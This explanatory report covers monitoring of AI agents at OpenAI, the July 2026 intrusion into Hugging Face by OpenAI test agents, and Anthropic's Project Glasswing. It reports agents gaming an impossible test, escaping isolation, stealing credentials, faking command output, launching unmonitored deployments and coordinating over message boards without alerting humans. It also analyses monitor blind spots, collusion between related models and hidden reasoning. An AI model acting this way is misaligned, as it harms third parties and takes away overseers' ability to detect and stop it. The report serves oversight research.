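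Sample size also matters. If employees had reported 30 cases, a monitor that misses one such case in ten would have about a 4% chance of catching all 30.

A better test is to plant attacks and count how many get through. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this with synthetic transcripts that contain the kind of thing a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag them, but not how many survive the later filters and reach a person. The figure that matters is the product of all the stages:

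overall detection rate = coverage × share flagged × share kept by the filters × share that reviewers recognise

With assumed values of 99.9%, 90%, 80% and 90%, the overall rate is 65%, even though no single stage is below 80%. GovAI wants companies to report how many planted attacks reach human review and how many of those the reviewers escalate. It adds that these percentages mean little unless the planted attacks resemble real ones.

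Human review is the least tested stage. Pistillo and colleagues found no company that had published a test of the people who read its alerts. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human reviewers, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The US Transportation Security Administration tests working airport screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens and recording how often they notice. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing reviewers in the same way, by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the agents' work. They work at Apollo Research, which already tests monitors for AI companies, so they have some stake in the idea, but it still seems sound.

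The monitor covered 99.9% of traffic. The missing 0.1% came mainly from custom or local set-ups, and OpenAI said it was working to close the gap. In the assumed 30 million sessions, 0.1% is 30,000 sessions, thirty times the number of moderate alerts. The gap may matter more than its size suggests, since unusual behaviour is likely to occur in unusual set-ups.

Later events support this. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a message board for getting round restrictions. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers found the 15,000 edits by searching the internet. A gap in monitoring coverage also contributed to the intrusion at Hugging Face in July. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

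METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March, which overlapped with the end of the five months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment (agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down. OpenAI's monitor found no scheming in the sessions it read, but this does not contradict the report, because METR was assessing what agents could have done.

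### Stopping an agent in time

A review that starts after a session ends cannot prevent harm done during it, such as a deleted database or a published password. The alert can only prompt a clean-up. Even a fast alert may not help much if nobody stops the agent quickly. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach a chatbot outside the company. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

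The delay would grow in a crisis. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week, so an incident that produced 5,000 alerts would take them nearly two years to review at that pace. They would speed up in an emergency, though nobody knows by how much.

OpenAI has since added a check that takes place before the agent acts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask the user before doing anything else. Under Auto-review, a second agent approves or refuses these requests instead, based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.

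In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, the user would have faced 720 requests, and people who face that many stop reading them. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had set Codex to allow any command that begins with "python", which permits almost anything.

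In synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an over-eager agent did something like weaken a security setting or send data where it shouldn't, so about one in ten would go ahead. When malicious instructions were planted in material the agent read, Auto-review refused 99.3% of the resulting actions of the most serious kinds, and 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says most of the extra misses were too minor to block. The rate for over-eager actions matters most, because the March monitor mostly found over-eagerness.

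Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review, and that it offers no protection against a scheming model. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. Actions inside the sandbox made up 93% of the sample. The slower monitor, which reads everything, is therefore still necessary.

### Strong monitors and related monitors

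The most obvious objection to the March system is that GPT-5.4 monitored agents built on the same or closely related models. If the model began to scheme, it might not report itself. Even without scheming, the monitor and the agent might overlook the same problems.

One of the monitor's developers responded in an online discussion shortly after the disclosure, agreeing that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it. But the developer thought the strongest models were still the best monitors on balance, because the misbehaviour seen so far mostly involved an excessive focus on finishing the task or appearing to finish it. OpenAI also runs several monitors, including older models, over every session.

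The first part of this reply has decent support. OpenAI tested many monitors on the reasoning of GPT-5 Thinking, and the larger and more capable ones generally did better. Monitors also improved when they had more time to reason. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a related experiment in which agents pursued a hidden second task alongside an ordinary one, while another model tried to detect it. The monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. There is also reason to expect a copy of an over-eager agent to judge it fairly well. The agent is under pressure to treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task, while the copy's only task is to judge.

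The older models help only to the extent that they catch bad sessions the strong monitor misses. If the strong monitor missed 10% of bad sessions and an older one missed 30%, 3% would get past both if their mistakes were independent, and 10% if the older one also missed everything the strong one did. Successive models from one company presumably share much of their training data, so the overlap is probably somewhere between these extremes. A rival company's model would be less closely related, but OpenAI is unlikely to want to send a rival its internal code.

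The reply is also based on the models of early 2026. By September, OpenAI had disclosed that its newer model, Astra, sometimes tries to evade oversight, according to The Next Web. This doesn't prove scheming, since an agent may evade a monitor merely to finish its task. But the more often agents treat the monitor as an obstacle, the more worrying it is to use a closely related model as the monitor.

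### Whether written reasoning stays informative

Another reader asked how OpenAI tests its monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The developer replied that an agent would first have to think of such an attack, and that at present it would do so in reasoning that the monitor can read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* states the basis for this confidence in its title. The developer also said that training models to obscure their reasoning, as a test, was a high priority. The monitor depends heavily on the chain of thought, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several competing companies, called a "new and fragile" opportunity.

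The opportunity exists because developers reward reasoning models for the final answer and try to avoid rewarding or penalising the reasoning. The model therefore learns to write down whatever helps it reach the answer and has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. For example, an agent doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the reasoning.

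OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December, is the broadest attempt to measure this, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some of them the researchers alter the task, for instance by planting a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. Others use mathematics problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to say which one the model used. In the rest, the researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it. The score is

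g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor scores zero if it flags everything or nothing. One that catches 80% of cases with a 5% false alarm rate scores 0.76.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. The clearest failure was on a test of sycophancy, where the reasoning gave little sign that the model was changing its answer to please the user. Two large runs of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, did not materially lower the scores, though two runs are limited evidence.

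Model size may be a bigger problem, because a larger network can do more of its thinking in its internal activations and write less of it down. OpenAI trained a family of models, once each, using amounts of computing that varied a hundredfold. At equal ability, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly, but it cost more to run. OpenAI calls the extra cost a monitorability tax. Companies that compete on price and speed will be tempted not to pay it.

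The researchers also tried asking models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done anything "sketchy". This helped, but most of the benefit came from the reasoning behind the replies, which suggests that models are more candid in their reasoning than in what they tell the user.

A follow-up in April 2026 corrected one alarming result. The December work had included a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, and scores on it seemed to fall late in training, as if models were learning to hide it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, trace the fall to a statistical mistake. For each problem the researchers ran the model 30 times with an instruction or hint that might change its behaviour and 30 times without, then calculated

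effect = rate of the behaviour with the change − rate without it

The old method kept every problem where the measured effect was above zero. But when the change does nothing, chance puts about half the problems above zero. If a model answers wrongly in five of 30 runs with the hint and three without, it probably has not sandbagged, and there is nothing in its reasoning for a monitor to find. The old method still counted that as a monitoring failure.

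The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem qualifies and the remaining 40% to score the monitor. A problem qualifies only if the effect in the first group is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. After about step 600 of training, fewer than a tenth of the problems qualified, and Guan and colleagues now report no score for that period. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that monitoring still worked, because by then the model was hardly sandbagging and there was almost nothing to detect.

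Google DeepMind reached a similar view by a different method. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether a person could follow the reasoning, and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several frontier models scored well on this measure when tested on hard benchmarks. Emmons and colleagues warn that the method measures ordinary reasoning and cannot replace tests on models that are trying to evade the monitor.

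The most serious challenge came in October 2026. Many researchers had accepted that a model's written reasoning may mislead when the model could have answered without it, but they expected it to be reliable on tasks too hard to do without writing things down, which presumably include carrying out a dangerous plan. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into four levels according to how much the model needs its written reasoning. It reports failures at all three of the lowest levels, the only ones tested, on realistic and difficult prediction tasks. A model might, for instance, need to write out the arithmetic of a forecast but still not say why it chose the starting figure. Predicting is different from sabotaging a code base over several hours, so the result does not overturn OpenAI's findings on agents. It does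 mean that the question about evasion can't be settled just by saying that the agent would have to write its plan down.

Training can also accidentally make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants can cause this, and lists other possible causes, including graders that see the reasoning by mistake. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

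*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish an indicator for each of five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. Assuming each had an independent 95% chance of holding, all five would hold only 77% of the time. OpenAI has promised to publish part of this information, in the form of monitorability scores, in the documentation of its future reasoning models for as long as it relies on the method.

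## The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. Agents in the test got past the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The monitor that had done well on OpenAI's coding agents was not running on these agents.

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 of them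 joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they expected an automated scorer to check their method. Many attacked Hugging Face to learn more about that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

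### Who noticed what

The dates below come mainly from the two companies' own accounts.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI detected scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
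| 5 July | After agents overloaded the internal service, responders found that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face, having detected an intrusion, cut off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible. |
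| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials on its own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. |
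| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published separate reports. |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), lists OpenAI's enquiry a day earlier, under 16 July.

The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. The tool worked, and responders identified the right test and the right message board, but they let the run go on, perhaps because scanning a network did not look alarming in a test of hacking. The company also failed to share information internally. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July either did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant, although colleagues had seen agents using one in May. They fixed the flaw they had found, but agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

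OpenAI then took eleven and a half days to notice. Hugging Face was much faster, and shut the agents out about two and a half days after they first got data from one of its servers, but this was still late in the attack. METR found that early on 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. The remaining agents went on stealing credentials and source code until the 13th.

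OpenAI never directly detected the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own research systems, and staff linked the two attacks only when they found the stolen credentials. They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained control of the machine their environment ran on.

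Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that California and New York require companies to disclose an AI safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's disclosure was therefore voluntary, and nobody could have counted on learning the cause. Hugging Face had gone to the local police before it knew who the attacker was, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under American computer crime law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped.

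### A monitor's accuracy and its coverage

A monitor's accuracy is how well it sorts the sessions it reads. Its coverage is how many of the relevant sessions it reads in the first place. Both limit what it can catch:

share of harmful sessions caught = share of harmful sessions the monitor reads × detection rate on those sessions

The first factor can be far lower than the share of *all* sessions that the monitor reads. Suppose a company runs a million sessions, its monitor reads 99% of them, and 100 are harmful. If the harmful sessions are spread evenly, a monitor with a 90% detection rate catches about 89. If 80 of them are instead in the unread 1%, because the company runs its most dangerous tests there, the same monitor catches 18.

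The 99.9% monitoring coverage that OpenAI reported in March was a share of internal coding traffic, so it did not include evaluations like ExploitGym. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation run on a separate system, which the company did not monitor by default. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a less precise figure for coverage of the coding agents themselves, "a significant majority".

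OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because it wanted to know the most that its models could do and its cyber classifiers would have blocked the hacking that the test was meant to measure. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads what agents do and alerts a person, since it would leave the measurement more or less intact. OpenAI explains this gap in monitoring by saying that it had built its monitoring of reasoning mainly for coding agents and had paid less attention to research workloads.

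### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI states that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the incident. It supports this claim with several tests, all run after the event, some more convincing than others.

The cyber classifiers would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though it did not test this. I see no reason to doubt METR's view, but the classifiers would presumably have flagged honest agents too, and in effect prevented the test, because the assigned task was to write a working exploit.

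OpenAI also tried giving the models the instructions and software setup that its coding product uses. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This preventive effect may not carry over to a large group of agents. A hundredfold cut would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract files.

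Auto-review, the second agent that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI tested. But in normal use it reviews only requests for extra permissions, so the test does not show how many of these actions would have reached it.

OpenAI's boldest claim is that the August version of the monitor that reads agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. There is good reason to believe this, because the agents were open in their reasoning. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The monitor would also have had many chances to flag an agent, since more than 50 were posting within a few hours of the first message on the main board. If it had only a 5% chance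 of flagging each one, and those chances were independent, it would have had a 92% chance of flagging at least one.

OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour, so testing it on the same incident gives little evidence of how it would do on a different one. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate with the claim. False alarms would matter a great deal here because nearly every agent in a hacking test is hacking something. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. With 30,000 agents and a false alarm rate of 1%, staff would have had 300 false alerts to sort through. A fairer test would run the monitor as it stood on 7 July over every session in the batch, including those in which the agent behaved well.

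Even a correct page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, staff had an accurate alert about the same test and decided to let it run.

### What METR concluded

METR did not confirm OpenAI's claim. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, and its investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

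Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part, but none alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting one. Developers therefore can't count on agents to report one another.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results, where an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true only if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts. Monitoring the agents' reasoning gives some protection, because the agents discussed the trick as they set it up.

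METR also had a problem with using a related model as a monitor. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It often described events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but could not rule it out.

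### How Hugging Face used AI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the intrusion. The company uses language models to separate real signs of trouble from daily noise in its security records, and several signals together revealed the attack. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also changed their alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place largely over a weekend, so the old arrangement had probably slowed their response.

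Hugging Face then had to find out what the attacker had done. It eventually recovered about 17,600 actions, which would take a person almost 300 hours to read at one minute each. The company had AI agents go through the log, rebuild the order of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours, when it would usually take days. In the later timeline that Schneier quotes, the company reports that the attacker had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

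Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. This is sensible advice, though it will be harder for a hospital to follow than for a company that hosts AI models.

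Willison argues more generally that defenders lack access to suitable models. METR's experience supports this: cyber classifiers also hindered its investigators while they were reading the transcripts, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers. They could ask for an exemption because they were working in OpenAI's offices. A company attacked on a Saturday would need to have arranged one in advance. Defenders can use open-weight models instead for now, but these are just as available to attackers.

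Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treats the incident as a real-world test of the idea that people will have plenty of their own AI to use against a rogue system, and thinks the idea failed the test. That conclusion seems too strong. At Hugging Face, AI found the intrusion and helped to explain it, although too late to prevent the theft. At OpenAI, the AI monitor best suited to the job was not switched on.

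### Agents that learn from one another

In a related incident the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber testing, which METR links to when noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. OpenAI was both developer and tester in its own incident. When an outside body does the testing, it and the developer must also agree on who monitors the agents and who can stop them.

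Message boards are a problem for any monitor that judges each session separately. At OpenAI some agents looked for credentials while others developed exploits or coordinated the work, so no single session contained the whole attack. Agents also influenced one another's actions. One paused rather than run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent posted "GO", it treated this as authorisation. A monitor that had read only the first agent's session up to the pause would have seen an agent behaving well.

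METR found that about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack until one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. Imitation was probably only part of the cause, because the discovery made the attack more useful and so gave the agents a practical reason to join.

A monitor should therefore take into account which other agents an agent is in contact with. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of cheating agents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 2% of isolated agents cheat, 27% of its alarms about them are correct. If 20% of the agents on a message board cheat, 82% of its alarms about that group are correct. Staff should respond much faster to an alarm about an agent in contact with a known cheat than to the same alarm about an isolated one. When they block a cheating agent, they also have to find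 out which other agents saw what it did, because those agents may already have copied its method.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it had made some changes by 26 August. It had shut down the research model behind most of the attack. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. For models in the class of Astra, its next model at the time, the rule covers all tool use. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the uncertainty that let the June run continue would have been a reason to pause it.

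OpenAI was still building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page. It was also still moving risky work into more isolated environments and training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible. This training could remove much of the motive, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved.

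The evidence that these changes were made comes mostly from OpenAI itself, and its later disclosures are not reassuring. In the case it disclosed in September, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, yet the agent ran for another two and a half hours. This may have happened before the 30-minute rule, or the alert may not have been severe enough for the rule to apply. In October OpenAI disclosed another failure of coverage, in which agents had launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

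The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved. Its own investigation at OpenAI did not meet that standard. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the list of questions, and METR could not run the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack.

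## Project Glasswing and the repair of software flaws

The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited flaws in ordinary software. Project Glasswing is an attempt to repair such flaws before attackers can use AI to find them. Anthropic started it on 7 April 2026 by giving a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that maintain important software, but not to the public. The model can find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them largely on its own.

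Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, and feared that some would release them without strong safeguards. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that defenders have already repaired, so even a few months' head start is useful. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026) reports that about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that people could no longer check, report and patch flaws as fast as the model found them.

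### One flaw from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is a cryptography library, a piece of software that other programs use to encrypt connections and confirm who is at the other end. Billions of devices use it. When one of them connects to a bank, the bank sends a certificate carrying a digital signature, and the library checks the signature. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept, and wrote a working exploit. With it, an attacker could have run a fake bank website that looked completely genuine.

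A person at Anthropic or one of six outside security firms normally checks a finding like this first, by reproducing the problem, reassessing its severity and looking for an existing fix. They then report the problem privately to the maintainers, who look after the software's code.

Anthropic follows the industry's usual timetable for making flaws public. It publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if the maintainers release a patch sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Before publishing the details, Anthropic posts only a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is unchanged.

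The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch, but this does not make every device safe. A router manufacturer, for example, has to add the new version of wolfSSL to its own software and release an update, which the router's owner then has to install. Some manufacturers no longer support their older models. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it widely.

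### What DARPA's competition had shown

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had already tested how much of this work AI could do without people. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, systems built by seven teams spent about 143 hours searching 53 software projects for flaws. The code came from open-source programs used in infrastructure and health care, and the organisers had planted most of the flaws.

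Together the systems found 54 of 70 known flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), in an average of 45 minutes, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, but *SoK*, a later analysis of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counts 25, of which the systems patched 12.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task. MeriTalk contrasts this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, which can run into thousands of dollars. The comparison is too generous to the AI systems, because a task could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in all, which at $152 per task comes to about 2,360 successful tasks, far more than the number of flaws. Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 known flaws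 that at least one team patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. One good system working alone would have cost less, because it would not have repeated the work of six others. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes the engineers' pay.

The most important result for Glasswing is that a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. The checks test whether the program builds, passes its tests and no longer fails on the input that exposed the flaw. Some patches passed by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds, without fixing its cause. Another gave images the wrong colours along their edges. When Zhang and colleagues ran two general coding agents on the planted flaws, experts found that 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's were wrong, although all had passed the automatic checks. For the two highest-scoring systems in the competition, the figures were about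 16% and 21%.

The systems' reliability affected their scores more than their skill did. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until something breaks, was enough to find 34 of the 63 flaws in the scored projects. Several systems missed flaws that fuzzing could find, for mundane reasons. For example, one large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably caused some systems to crash.

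Models have since become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Patching has probably improved too, but only a similar check by experts would show how much.

### The first count, in May 2026

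Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can build open-source code into a product, so one flaw may affect thousands of products. The table shows the status of the serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% of candidates |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of those rated high or critical |
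| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | |
| Serious flaws patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

Some of the 530 reported flaws are not among the 1,094 in the row above, because some maintainers asked for everything the model had found. For those reports, Anthropic relied on the model's own rating.

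Nine in ten is a good rate for a technology whose bug reports many maintainers had dismissed as slop a year earlier. The severity ratings were less accurate, since more than a quarter of the candidates checked were real flaws but less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic applied the 62% rate to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That assumes the unchecked candidates are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones, and they may be less likely if reviewers began with the most promising.

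Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day periods had not ended, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who write patches already had too much to do. Later totals make clear that the 90-day periods were not the main problem. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November it knew of 629. Even if all of those patches had fixed flaws reported by May, 967 of the 1,596 would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of the 967 were probably never real flaws, because Anthropic had sent most of the early reports unchecked.

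### The November dispute

On 9 November the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard, updated a week earlier, lists 629 flaws patched and 5,087 reported, in 680 projects. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic's records but measure different things.

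| Count on 2 November 2026 | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude models produced, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside security firm has examined |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firm judged real, including repeats and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 reported after review and 3,225 sent directly without it |
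| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainers have released a fix |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 217 | Entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public list of findings |

Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of 0.6%, while dividing 629 by 5,087 gives 12%. The lower figure includes tens of thousands of candidates that maintainers have never heard about, so it is weak evidence of how they respond to reports. It better reflects the share of all candidates that anyone has dealt with, although nobody knows how many of the unchecked ones are real.

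In *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the two accounts, Cornelißen (2026) finds that VulnCheck quotes the individual numbers correctly but draws conclusions from some of them that the data do not support. The 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while the 217 includes only those that the ledger marks as fixed.

Anthropic has not explained why the ledger lags so far behind. The 45-day wait after a patch may account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard already showed 421 flaws patched. The wait for those flaws should have ended by late October. The ledger therefore looks incomplete and is a poor basis for measuring the trend. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November report,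 found only 15 more fixes in the ledger in two months, while Anthropic's total for patched flaws rose by 208 over roughly the same period.

VulnCheck also misreads the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings. Delay is still a reasonable worry. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic also has a large backlog of confirmed flaws. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the other 4,147 are repeats or were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

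The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about 17% of the candidates and give priority to those that look most serious. A confirmed flaw may still matter little to the maintainer. Among flaws in the September ledger with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

VulnCheck also counted the CVE records (numbered entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that credit Anthropic. It found 442, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks using only two of the flaws. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing program, that let strangers read a site's database. VulnCheck takes the low number of attacks as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful repair programme would also lead to few attacks, so the low number doesn't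 show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

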